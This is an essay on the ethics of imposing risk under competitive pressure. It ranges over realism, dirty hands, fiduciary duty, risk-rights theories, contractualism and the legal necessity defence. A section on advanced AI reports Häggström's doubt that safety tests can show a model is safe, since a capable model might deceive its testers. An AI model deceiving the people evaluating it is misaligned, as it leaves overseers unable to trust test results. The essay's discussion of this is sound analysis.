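Realists have sometimes defended that further premise for emergencies. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* argues that when a state's independence and survival are in danger, its leaders should do whatever is required to preserve them. Hendrickson concedes that nothing literally forces a statesman to act, and that a measure seems necessary only because someone has already made the moral choice to put the state's survival first. Since the permission covers only extreme situations, it implies that ordinary restraints are binding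 the rest of the time.

Hendrickson reports that the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel agreed that a state has a right to whatever is necessary for its preservation, but only if the means are not unjust in themselves. Thomas Jefferson placed the duty to save the country above obedience to written law, and gave the example of George Washington, who levelled the suburbs of Yorktown while besieging the town. That example concerned property, and extending it to the lives of people in a country that isn't at war takes much more argument.

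Many writers on international affairs try to compromise by saying that morality binds states until a "vital" interest is at stake. In *Middle-Ground Ethics*, Nardin (2011) thinks this is incoherent without some theory of how an interest can nullify an obligation. One possible theory is that a state's survival matters because people's lives depend on it, but then the lives of outsiders must count too.

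Hendrickson also admits that appeals to necessity lead to many abuses, and that these are no accident. It is unclear what "self" a state must preserve, and relations between states make it hard to tell security from survival. This is a serious problem for claims of competitive necessity, because a rival's lead in some technology may make a country less secure without threatening its existence, yet officials can easily describe it as a threat to survival. Realists have been among the best critics of this habit. McQueen (2014), in *Political Realism and Moral Corruption*, shows that Morgenthau worried about people who invert Kant's categorical imperative by mistaking standards that suit their own position for universal laws. He thought the tendency was stronger in nations than in individuals, because citizens who must restrain their own desire for power can satisfy it through their country.

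### Dirty hands

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) defended a different kind of special treatment for politicians in *Political Action*, arguing that a leader may sometimes do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral wrong. This is known as the problem of dirty hands.

In Walzer's first example, a good candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, who wants control over school construction contracts. Walzer thinks that, if the candidate ought to win, we should hope he makes the deal and has scruples about it. In the second example, a newly elected leader trying to end a colonial war learns that bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around a city. He orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where they are, although he believes that torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks the leader has committed a moral crime and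 should acknowledge his guilt, not just feel terrible afterwards.

The view sounds contradictory, and there are two simple ways to remove the contradiction. The philosopher Kai Nielsen held that the leader should choose the lesser evil and is not guilty for doing so, though he may feel guilty. Absolutists, who think that some acts are never permissible, reply that he should not order the torture. Walzer argues that the first solution doesn't fit how we treat moral rules. When we break a rule for good reasons, we still act as though it applies. We offer excuses as well as justifications, and we rarely feel proud of ourselves.

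A defender of dirty hands may instead appeal to the politician's role. Lawyers and doctors have special duties, such as confidentiality, and perhaps political leaders have special duties that override ordinary morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a role has moral force only because more general moral considerations support it, and that those considerations override the role in emergencies. In the Tarasoff case, a university counsellor in California learned that his client planned to kill a former girlfriend. He told the police, who took no further action, and the client killed her. A court later held that he should also have warned her or her family. The threat to an outsider's life overrode a duty to a client, which is the opposite of what the dirty hands defence requires.

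Walzer's account of dirty hands gives only limited support to the argument from competition. He says that politicians have to hustle and lie because others are ready to do so, and those others "set the terms of the competition". But the candidate in his example may make a wrongful deal only on the assumption that this election ought to be won. It is not enough that his opponent would otherwise win, since both candidates could give that reason. The deal also remains wrong, and Walzer thinks that a leader who does wrong in order to do good must bear a definite penalty before his hands are clean again. A government that says it had no choice, and expects nobody to reproach it, cannot rely on his argument.

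The problem of dirty hands also arises outside government. Walzer thought it was most dramatic in politics, because politicians claim to act for others while serving themselves, rule over people, and use violence, but he accepted that we can get our hands dirty in private life, and sometimes should. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, goes further and argues for detaching the problem from politics. If they are right, any agent might face such a choice, so the problem cannot be used to distinguish states from individuals.

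### What managers owe to owners

Milton Friedman gave the best-known corporate version of the argument from duty in a 1970 essay on the social responsibility of business. He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible. An executive who spends the firm's money on other social goals is, on this view, spending someone else's money. In the case of the two chemical plants, a director could say that she would personally be glad to wait a year for the safer design, but that the delay would cost the shareholders their investment and she has no right to be generous with their money.

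Friedman's doctrine requires managers to follow the basic rules of society, including ethical custom as well as law, so it does not permit them to do whatever is profitable. More importantly, if the townspeople have a claim not to be exposed to the greater danger, shareholders never had a right to demand the money the firm would make by exposing them, so building slowly isn't generosity towards the town.

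Suppose one person owns and manages the plant, and accepts that she may not build in haste. She then sells it to 1,000 investors and stays on as manager, promising to maximise their returns. If her duty to them permitted haste, the sale would have weakened the residents' claim to safety without anyone asking them. People could then escape almost any moral prohibition by promising someone else that they would break it. An old legal maxim holds that nobody can give what he does not have. The investors had no permission to endanger the town, so they could not give it to their manager.

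Her duty does have some force. It may forbid her to give up a safe and profitable project merely because she dislikes it, and it may require her to compete hard in ways that wrong nobody. If it is truly unclear whether the owners' plan is permissible, she may owe them a careful inquiry before she abandons it.

### The strict view and its difficulties

The opposite extreme from realism is the view that a group, such as a state or a company, can have only the permissions its members could have as individuals.

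The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009), that the moral principles governing killing between individuals also apply in war. He rejects the traditional view, which Walzer defends, that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side is in the wrong. If an armed robber attacks a bank guard, the guard's resistance does not give the robber a right to shoot in self-defence, and McMahan thinks a soldier in an unjust war is in much the same position. His government's declaration of war does not give him a permission to kill that he would otherwise lack. The facts are harder to discover in a war than in a bank robbery, and this may excuse him.

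Michael Huemer extends the same approach to government in general in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He imagines a villager who responds to local crime by capturing vandals at gunpoint and locking them in his basement. The villager later demands a fee from his neighbours for this service and threatens to lock them up too if they don't pay. Most people would find this outrageous, though governments do something similar. Huemer considers possible reasons for judging governments differently, such as consent, democracy or good results, and concludes that none gives states the special authority they claim.

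He does allow coercion in emergencies, but only as much as the danger requires. If a lifeboat is taking on water and the other passengers refuse to bail, one passenger may force them to at gunpoint, but he may not then use the gun to make them hand over $50.

If the strict view is correct, step 3 follows. But the view has implications that many people will not accept. Huemer's lifeboat case might justify enough taxation to prevent a collapse of order, but it is hard to see how it could justify taxes for schools, museums or ordinary welfare payments. Nagel thought redistributive taxation could not be broken down into many individual acts that each satisfy private morality. Huemer accepts that most of what governments do is unjust, and he ends his book by defending anarchism. Readers who are more confident that public schools are justified than that Huemer's premises are true will reject the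 premises instead.

Punishment is almost as difficult. A private person may fight off a burglar, but few people think she may try him herself and imprison him for five years. John Locke held that everyone would have a right to punish in a world without government, though he admitted that this would seem a very strange doctrine. Even if he was right, we need to explain why individuals lose that right when courts exist. The natural explanation is that courts, as institutions, are less biased, follow public rules and hear both sides, which a private avenger could not easily match.

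The argument against competitive necessity doesn't depend on the strict view. Taxes and prison sentences fall mainly on people who live under the institution that imposes them, share its protection, and can at least in principle challenge it in court. If those facts help justify the state's special powers, as Nagel's account suggests, the powers do not automatically extend to people for whom none of those facts hold.

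### What a mandate can cover

A government may argue that its citizens elected it to keep them safe, and a board that its shareholders voted for the project. Such mandates change what leaders may do. Citizens can agree to make sacrifices themselves for a common goal, and shareholders can agree to risk their money on a new plant. An elected government may also have a claim to decide for a minority that voted the other way.

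Nagel warned against explaining this last power by consent. He called it "a desperate measure" to say that everybody who pays taxes or is drafted has agreed to it by voting or using public services. He thought a legislature's authority rests partly on having to answer to voters periodically and partly on constitutional protections for individual rights. So a mandate might give leaders power over someone either because it expresses her consent or because it comes from an institution that has to answer to her and protect her.

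A state's democratic mandate doesn't extend to outsiders. Suppose its chemical plants stand near a border and a town of 10,000 lies on the other side. If 40 million citizens vote for haste, they show how much they want it, but no resident of the town has consented, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't change that. The government doesn't have to face the residents at the next election, and its constitution may give them no rights.

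Walzer's own account of the state supports the same conclusion, though he developed it to explain why countries should usually not invade one another. *The Moral Standing of States* (Walzer, 1980) describes a government as its citizens' instrument, bound to defend them against foreigners, and derives the moral force of a political community from the rights of its members. Lichtenberg similarly treats sovereignty as a stand-in for the rights a government has because of its relationship with the people inside its borders. That relationship gives a government a strong claim to run its own country without interference, but it is difficult to see how it could authorise the government to endanger outsiders.

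A company's mandate is narrower than a state's, because most citizens of its own country are not members of it. Its shareholders cannot consent to risk on behalf of people who live near its plant. A democratic state might pass a law permitting the plant, which could give the company a stronger justification for imposing the risk on that state's residents if the law properly protected them. The law would not settle what the company may do to a town abroad.

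It is sometimes permissible to affect outsiders without giving them a vote. For example, foreigners may lose their jobs when a government changes interest rates or a company introduces a better product. But such acts must be justified by their effects on outsiders and the reasons for them, and the support of insiders cannot substitute for that justification.

### Exemptions and relevant facts

People who say that a firm or state is special may mean that it is exempt from individual morality, or they may be pointing to a fact that would matter for anyone. A useful test is to imagine an individual in the same position, with the facts kept as similar as possible, and ask whether that person would also be permitted to impose the risk.

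A government may quarantine a traveller who has a deadly infection, though a private person normally may not lock up her neighbours. But the captain of a ship in mid-ocean may confine an infected passenger to a cabin, because he is responsible for the others on board and nobody else can protect them. The government's permission therefore depends at least partly on the danger and its responsibility for others, conditions that can also apply to an individual. A government that said it could confine people simply because it is a government would be claiming an exemption from individual morality.

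Some relevant features, such as a system of courts or an elected legislature, can belong only to institutions, so the test has to be whether the feature would count in favour of any institution that had it, including a rival. Impartial courts are a reason to trust any state that has them with the power to punish. Size alone is not a reason to trust a state with that power, as the gang of robbers shows.

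The most important fact in governments' favor is that millions of people may depend on them for protection. This can give a government's claim of self-protection much more weight than the same claim from someone who had only himself to lose. Their dependence is a reason to protect them, but outsiders also have lives to lose. A ship's captain may confine an infected passenger to save the rest, but his duty to his passengers does not entitle him to put the man ashore in a crowded port where he will infect hundreds of strangers.

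Other facts about groups weigh against exempting them. Limited liability usually means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if their company kills many people, so they may favour risks that a sole owner who could lose everything would refuse. Large organisations divide decisions among many people, each of whom may feel that somebody else is responsible. They can also do far more damage than most individuals. A person working alone could rarely build either of the two plants, let alone put a country at risk.

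## When it is permissible to impose risk without consent

If firms and states have no general exemption from individual morality, the argument depends heavily on what an individual may do. Under step 1, an individual may not gravely endanger outsiders merely because he has a rival. But people routinely endanger strangers without their consent. Anyone who drives through a town, for example, slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die. A defender of step 1 has to explain why driving is permissible and building the chemical plant hastily is not.

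### Forbidding everything or adding everything up

One explanation is that people have a right that others not endanger them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating the victim's rights. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive, burn coal or visit a friend while coming down with a cold. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions to this "Paralysis Problem". The first is a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate the right. The second allows people to infringe the right if they compensate those they endanger.

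The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) reports a difficulty Nozick saw in setting a threshold below which imposing a risk violates no one's rights. We traditionally think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If harms that are certain have no minimum size, it is hard to see what would justify a minimum for probable harms.

Professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each harm by its severity, and accept a risk if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this ignores who gets the benefits and who gets the harm. A polluting factory may be good for Sweden as a whole while its neighbours bear all the health risk and receive little of the money.

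Hansson gives an example in which gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman can stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released, so minimizing expected deaths would mean sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him.

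He grants that adding up risks works well for large numbers of similar accidents. If compulsory seat belts would reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. But a nuclear war would not be one of many similar events, so its risk would not average out in this way.

### Rights and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick considers whether people could pay for the risks they impose. Death is the hardest case, because the victim cannot collect. He suggests that whoever imposes the risk might promise to pay the estate of anyone killed, and that people could sell the right to this payment while alive. Suppose firm A promises $1 million for each resident its hasty plant kills. With a 4% chance of disaster, a resident could sell the right for at most $40,000. But A would owe $10 billion all at once, just after its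 plant had killed 10,000 people. Few buyers would believe the promise, so residents would get much less than $40,000.

Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity must sometimes compensate the person they stop. Forbidding an epileptic to drive puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so those who become safer should compensate him. But people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. A factory's neighbours also owe nothing to a manufacturer who is forbidden to use an efficient but very dangerous process, because losing his most profitable option does not put him at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation.

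Firm A is in almost exactly this position, because it may still build slowly. Its director could reply that building slowly will ruin the firm. Nozick allows that perhaps the neighbours should compensate someone for the ban if the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, though he considers that supposition extravagant. A's owner would then have a claim to money, but the town could still forbid the plant.

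In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) doubts that we have a right against risk as such. In one of her cases, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the highway, and a passer-by sees it just in time. If every risk infringed a right, the man would also have wronged someone in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Limiting the right to high risks doesn't help much, because the log might have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a death, and no single one of these is *the* harm whose probability matters.

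Thomson thinks it is wrong to play Russian roulette on an unsuspecting man, even if the gun doesn't fire and he never finds out. She explains that the act imposed a high risk on him and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. Smith, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, points out that we treat some risks very seriously even when they never result in harm. The person in danger or a bystander may use even extreme force to prevent the act, and it may be legitimate to punish the agent severely if they had no strong reason or excuse.

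So A's haste may be wrong even if the residents have no right against A. A 4% chance of death is high, and it is clear what the harm would be. But Thomson accepts that there can be good reasons to impose even a high risk, and A's director will say that competition from B is one.

### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that can be overridden, and then asks which reasons are good enough to override it.

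Hansson would permit imposing a risk on someone if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He reaches this criterion by revising simpler ones. Allowing a risk whenever someone gets a greater benefit from it would permit endangering one person for another's gain. Requiring that the benefit go to the person in danger would forbid driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from the journeys of strangers. Driving becomes permissible again if people may impose the same risk on each other when all of them are better off as a result. But people also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes what you buy. Hansson's final criterion covers these exchanges too.

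This criterion is still too permissive, because it would allow a society in which one class is safe and comfortable while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final criterion adds that the system must be *equitable*, so that people exposed to its risks get a fair share of its advantages. He calls the proposal preliminary.

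Some chemical plants could meet this criterion, but both of A's designs would have difficulty meeting it. Hansson reports that proposals for the level below which a risk of death is no longer a concern are usually 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. Even the slow plant's 1% risk is a hundred times that last figure. The slow plant would need to benefit the residents greatly, and the hasty plant would need to benefit them even more.

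A's director might answer that competition is a social system of risk-taking that benefits everyone. The residents buy cheaper and better goods because firms try to overtake each other, and A's haste is part of that. This is a reasonable argument for competition but a poor one for A's haste, because if every firm had to meet the same safety standard, the residents would keep nearly all the benefits of competition without the extra danger. Hansson's criterion doesn't settle whether we should judge the whole economy or just the practice of letting firms hurry. If we judge the whole economy, almost any risk could pass the test of advantage, because nearly everyone is better off than they would be without an economy. Whether a risk was permissible would then depend mostly on the requirement of equity.

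### What each person could reasonably reject

Contract theories base permissibility on what people would agree to. Requiring everyone's *actual* agreement brings back paralysis, since each resident could veto his neighbour's car and the neighbour could veto his coal fire. Many philosophers have therefore imagined people choosing rules without knowing what position they will have in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two versions. John Harsanyi's choosers think they are equally likely to be anyone and pick the highest average benefit, which again requires adding up benefits and harms across people. John Rawls's choosers know nothing about the probabilities and make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls's rule could not distinguish between the two designs if we applied it to their outcomes, because the worst outcome of both is a dead town.

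T. M. Scanlon's contractualism does not use this imagined ignorance. It holds that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. We judge whether a rejection is reasonable by comparing individuals' objections one by one, rather than adding them together. For a risky act, the result depends on whether we compare these objections before or after we know the outcome.

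If we compare people's objections after an accident, a pedestrian killed by a car has a much stronger objection to driving than any motorist has to having to walk, so driving again seems to be forbidden. If we compare their objections beforehand, each person weighs a small danger against the advantages of living with cars, and for most people the advantages are greater.

Thomson is not a contractualist, but she gives an argument for judging an act by people's prospects beforehand. Six track workers draw lots for their positions in the morning. Later, a runaway trolley is about to kill five of them, and a bystander can divert it so that it kills the sixth instead. Before the draw, each worker has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the bystander will divert the trolley and a one-in-six chance if he won't, so it is to everyone's advantage that he divert it. Later, they learn only who will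 die if he diverts it, and Thomson argues that this doesn't take away his permission to do so.

The beforehand test protects people from concentrated danger, but it can favour the option likely to kill more people. In the gas leak, the repairman's objection to a 90% chance of death is far stronger than any neighbour's objection to a 0.1% chance, so the test favours releasing the gas, although about ten people will probably die. The test also takes no account of whether people die together. If 10,000 people scattered across a country each have a separate 3% chance of dying, about 300 of them will almost certainly die, whereas the residents below the plant will all die or all survive. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, but many people would consider the loss of an entire town worse.

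If disaster strikes, the hasty plant can't be justified to the residents, whether it is judged before or after the disaster. Beforehand, each resident bears an extra three percentage points of risk in return for getting some chemicals a year earlier. Afterwards, the residents have died so that A could keep its customers.

If A's plant never explodes, that does not show A was right to build it. In an example from Hansson, an engineer lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Most people would say she still acted wrongly. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek holds that we should judge such acts by the evidence a reasonable person would have had after investigating with reasonable care. A board deciding whether to build has only that evidence, so it cannot rely on good luck.

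### Whether a competitor's gain counts

Even a simple sum of costs and benefits does not give a competitor's gain full weight, because most of that gain is a rival's loss. If A wins $50 million of business by opening first, B loses roughly $50 million by opening second. The money A fears losing is therefore mostly not a loss to society, since it would go to B instead. Society gains only the benefit to customers of getting chemicals sooner, plus any advantage of having A rather than B supply them.

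In Hansson's theory, A's profit helps to justify endangering people only if those people share in it. Contractualists would let A's owners object to losing their investment, but that objection is weaker than a resident's objection to a substantial extra chance of death. A could offer the residents a large share of its profits, and would have their consent if they freely accepted. But it could not go ahead after they refused just because it considered the payment good enough.

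A state that fears conquest has more than money to lose, so it may have a defence of necessity that A lacks.

### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish three roles: deciding on a risk, benefiting from it, and being exposed to it. They take their classification of how these roles combine from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. When one party decides and benefits while another is exposed, they call the relationship a negative externality, and they warn that the decision-maker may take more risks because someone else will suffer if things go wrong. By contrast, Microsoft decided on a risk and bore it itself for users' benefit when it promised to pay the legal costs of users whose work with some of its AI tools infringed copyright.

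A's haste at the plant puts the residents below it at risk, which is a negative externality. Competition from B gives A more reason to hurry, but the residents are still exposed to the risk and have no say in it. If the director lived below the plant too, she would have more reason to be careful, but that would not entitle her to decide for her neighbours.

Douglas and colleagues also use Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of a *dominating* risk imposition. A risk imposition is dominating when one party depends on another who has more power and can impose risks without effective control by those exposed. Their example is a self-driving taxi service. The passengers chose to ride, and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to share the road with its cars, and they cannot stop it except by campaigning to change the law.

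This account explains why rules and accountability matter even when nobody gets hurt. It does not determine how much risk is acceptable, since a well-regulated plant might still be too dangerous. Accountability also works badly for catastrophes, because if A kills all the residents, none of them can demand an explanation.

### The consent of a population

Häggström applies similar concerns to advanced AI. In his example, a taxi driver wants to jump over an opening bridge, but his passengers refuse. The driver would die too if the jump failed, but that doesn't entitle him to ignore their refusal. The same is true of the head of an AI company who might die along with everyone else.

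A company cannot ask eight billion people for consent the way a driver can ask passengers. Häggström concedes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, does not extend easily to whole populations. If everyone has a veto, large projects become impossible, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. If a majority can overrule the rest, some people face the danger without having consented. He agrees with Hansson that majority rule shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

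He thinks companies would still need democratic consent, which would require elections in which the risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In August 2025 he saw no such elections.

In the example of the plants, a vote by the town would carry considerable weight. If 6,000 residents voted for the hasty plant and 4,000 against, the minority would at least have lost to people who faced the same danger. A vote by the whole country would carry less weight, since most voters would get the chemicals without the risk. For a technology that could kill everyone, the vote would have to be worldwide.

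### The Faust parameter

If we cannot get everyone's consent and will not forbid every risk, we need to know how much risk is too much. Häggström notes that even crossing the street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He would not object to an AI model with a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss, because with eight billion people it comes to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

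Häggström takes the term *Faust parameter* from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who used it in 2023 for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to name a figure but says that his is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits in percentage terms. Others dispute that estimate, but he thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their safety tests can show this, because no set of tests covers every situation and a sufficiently capable model might deceive the testers.

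The parameter describes how much one person is willing to gamble. Faust, in the legend, bargained with his own soul, but this gamble also puts other people at risk. Hansson observes that it makes a moral difference whether I risk my own life or someone else's to make my fortune, and that difference matters here too. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk is a reason to think that others might accept it, but it doesn't amount to their consent.

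Aaronson's figure also applies to AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it separately to each release. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster over *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of disaster is then about 18% over ten releases and just over 50% over 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

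The total risk can grow just as quickly when the risks are not independent. All the models might share one hidden danger, so that surviving the first release shows the later ones are safer. But suppose developers estimate the risk afresh before each release and go ahead whenever the new estimate is 2%. If their estimates are right, each 2% is the chance of disaster given that everyone has survived so far, and these chances add up exactly as independent risks would.

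Competition makes this problem worse. If five companies each release two models a year, they reach 35 releases in three and a half years, and each can truthfully say it never took more than a 2% risk. Step 2 gives every company the same permission, so a tolerable limit has to cover all of them together. Thomson makes a related point about the log on the highway. One log may endanger hardly anyone, but the danger is much greater if everybody may dump debris there, which is part of the reason for a law against it.

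### The danger of refusing

Refusing a risky technology can also be dangerous. Nicholas Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone now alive will die unless artificial general intelligence prevents it. He would therefore accept a substantial risk of extinction rather than stop AI development entirely, and he thinks most living people would take that gamble for a chance at immortality. He also thinks that anyone who drives to work already endangers others and so cannot consistently object to imposing risk. In his view, once we argue about how large a risk is acceptable, we have become consequentialists.

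Hansson's theory answers the last two points. Driving can be permissible as part of an arrangement that benefits the people it endangers, and that doesn't make every other danger permissible. We can also consider how large a risk is without having to add up everyone's gains and losses, since we can consider who bears it too.

Decker's prediction about what people would accept is more important. If the technology improved each person's prospects, it would pass the beforehand test. But people's prospects differ. Someone of 90 may have little to lose by gambling on immortality, whereas a child might lose 80 years of life. Waiting is also possible. About 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of the world's population. Even if the technology ended all death the day it arrived, a year's delay that reduced the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point would, on average, save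 more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay.

The argument from the danger of refusing would succeed in a different version of the two-plant example. Suppose A's plant will make a medicine for a disease that kills 5% of the town every year. Waiting a year for the safer design would lead to about 500 deaths from the disease, while building in haste would cause about 300 extra deaths on average. Haste would then make the residents safer, so they would have a good reason to accept it.

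A should still ask the people it would put at risk for their consent. Thomson thinks a surgeon may cut off an unconscious man's leg to save his life, but if the man is awake and able to answer, the surgeon must ask him first. If the medicine is what justifies A's haste, A would have the same reason to hurry even if its competitor, B, did not exist.

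## When necessity justifies endangering the innocent

If A's plant makes a medicine that the town needs, A can argue that its haste will help save the lives of the people it endangers. An agent who claims self-protection can't make that argument. He argues that restraint would ruin him or let a rival conquer him, and that he may therefore endanger people who have nothing to do with the rivalry. Lawyers call this a plea of necessity and attach strict conditions to it.

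### What "necessity" means

An act is necessary only for some purpose. When A's director says that haste is necessary, she means that A needs it to keep its customers. She could build slowly, but she thinks the result would be bad enough to justify haste. *State responsibility* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, likewise distinguishes a government's plea of necessity from *force majeure*, in which a state's conduct is involuntary. A government that pleads necessity has made a choice and has to give reasons for it.

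Necessity also differs from self-defence. The American judges who tried the German arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp in *United States v Krupp* (1948) explained that someone who defends himself repels a wrong, while someone who pleads necessity invades another person's right. A state that shoots down an invader's aircraft acts against its attacker. The residents below A's plant have attacked nobody, so A cannot call its haste self-defence, however unfairly B behaves.

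### Dudley and Stephens

In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, and its crew of four escaped in an open boat with almost no food. After 20 days the captain, Thomas Dudley, killed the youngest of them, Richard Parker, who was 17 or 18 and very weak. Edwin Stephens had agreed to the killing and Edmund Brooks had not, but all three ate the body. A passing ship rescued them four days later.

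In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he would probably have died first. It left the judges to decide whether killing him was murder. Lord Coleridge and four other judges of the Queen's Bench Division unanimously held that it was.

The defendants' best authority was Francis Bacon, who thought that a shipwrecked man could justifiably push another off a plank to save himself. Lord Coleridge preferred the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a man whose attacker will kill him unless he kills someone else "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Coleridge added that nobody has an unqualified duty to preserve his own life. In a shipwreck, a captain may have a duty to give up his life for his crew.

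Coleridge also asked who was to judge this kind of necessity, since the defendants' principle would leave the decision to the person who profits from it. He asked why the men had chosen the boy, Parker. They had no more need to kill him than to kill one of themselves, and he was the least able to resist. Another judge, Grove, remarked that if they were justified in killing Parker, then without a rescue two of the survivors would have been justified in killing the third, and the stronger of those two in killing the weaker, so three people might be killed to give the fourth a chance of surviving.

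These objections also apply to A's director. She would decide how badly A needed to hurry, and A would keep the profits. The residents did not cause A's difficulties and are at risk only because they live near the site. Something like Grove's sequence can also happen between companies. If A cuts a year from its schedule to survive against B, B may have to cut another year to survive against A.

The case is an imperfect precedent for competition. Dudley's act was certain to kill Parker, whereas A imposes a 4% chance of death. Lord Coleridge also excluded "all the incidents of war", so his judgment does not by itself refute a plea of necessity from a government trying to defend its country.

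### The legal conditions

The American Law Institute proposed a more permissive rule in its Model Penal Code, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. Under section 3.02, a person has a defence if he believes his act is necessary to avoid a harm to himself or somebody else, and that harm is greater than the one the law he breaks is meant to prevent. In a standard example, a man breaches a dike, drowning one or two people, because it would otherwise burst elsewhere and destroy a village. If only the number of lives saved and lost counted, even Dudley and Stephens might have had a defence.

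The judge or jury, not the person who acted, decides which harm is greater, according to *§ 22.05. Model Penal Code*, part of a treatise on criminal law. The Code's necessity section is much less influential than its fame suggests. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, shows that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and the remaining states have restricted it heavily.

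Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation to another state only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The state may not use the plea if it contributed to the emergency, or if the obligation itself rules the plea out. Necessity can never excuse breaking certain fundamental rules, such as the prohibitions of aggression and genocide.

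The Commission requires objective evidence of a grave and imminent peril, so a government's fear is not enough. In one arbitration, the Ottoman Empire argued that its finances excused a delay in paying Russian claimants. The tribunal accepted that a state might be excused if payment would destroy it, but thought it a clear exaggeration to say that paying six million francs would do so. The peril must be imminent because time usually brings other options or shows that the danger was not real. A distant peril can count as imminent only if it is already certain and inevitable.

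A state cannot plead necessity if it had a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The Commission's *State responsibility* counts cooperation with other states as an alternative. One of its examples is a destructive competition. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate a population of fur seals. The Russian foreign minister pleaded absolute necessity, but he called the measures provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. Unlike most competitors who plead necessity, Russia was trying to justify stopping a race rather than joining one.

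**Less harm done than avoided.** In the Commission's explanation of Article 25, the interest a state protects must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not merely from the state's own point of view. This is milder than the article's wording, which suggests that a state may never seriously impair other states' essential interests. Even on the milder reading, a state may not sacrifice its neighbour's essential interest to save an equal one of its own.

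A plea of necessity can fail if the person or state making it helped to create the emergency. Hungary stopped work on a joint dam project on the Danube and pleaded necessity, citing the danger to the environment. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, partly because Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who negligently caused an emergency loses the defence only against charges for which negligence is enough to convict. The Colorado Statutes' *Choice of evils* (2026) is stricter and limits the defence to situations that did not arise from any conduct of the person claiming it.

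As a moral rule, the strict version goes too far. A captain who carelessly sails into a storm may still throw cargo overboard to save his passengers. We should blame him for his navigation without requiring him to let them drown. But he would need a much stronger justification for sinking another boat to save them.

An agent that meets all the conditions can still have obligations. The Commission leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate those it harmed. It warns that without the possibility of compensation, a state might shift the burden of defending its own interests onto an innocent third state, as A would shift its burden onto the town.

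### Flick and Krupp

After the Second World War, American tribunals at Nuremberg tried German industrialists for using forced labour. The defendants argued that the government had set production quotas, that only prisoners and deported workers were available to meet them, and that the regime would have punished them severely for refusing.

The first of these trials ran from April to December 1947. The defendants were the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five others (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals*, 1949). The tribunal accepted the plea for four of them and acquitted them on this charge. It convicted Flick and his colleague Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger quota of freight cars for one of their plants and helped obtain Russian prisoners to build the cars. In a passage that the tribunal in the Krupp case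 quoted, the judges found that the two men had acted to keep the plant near full production, not from compulsion or fear.

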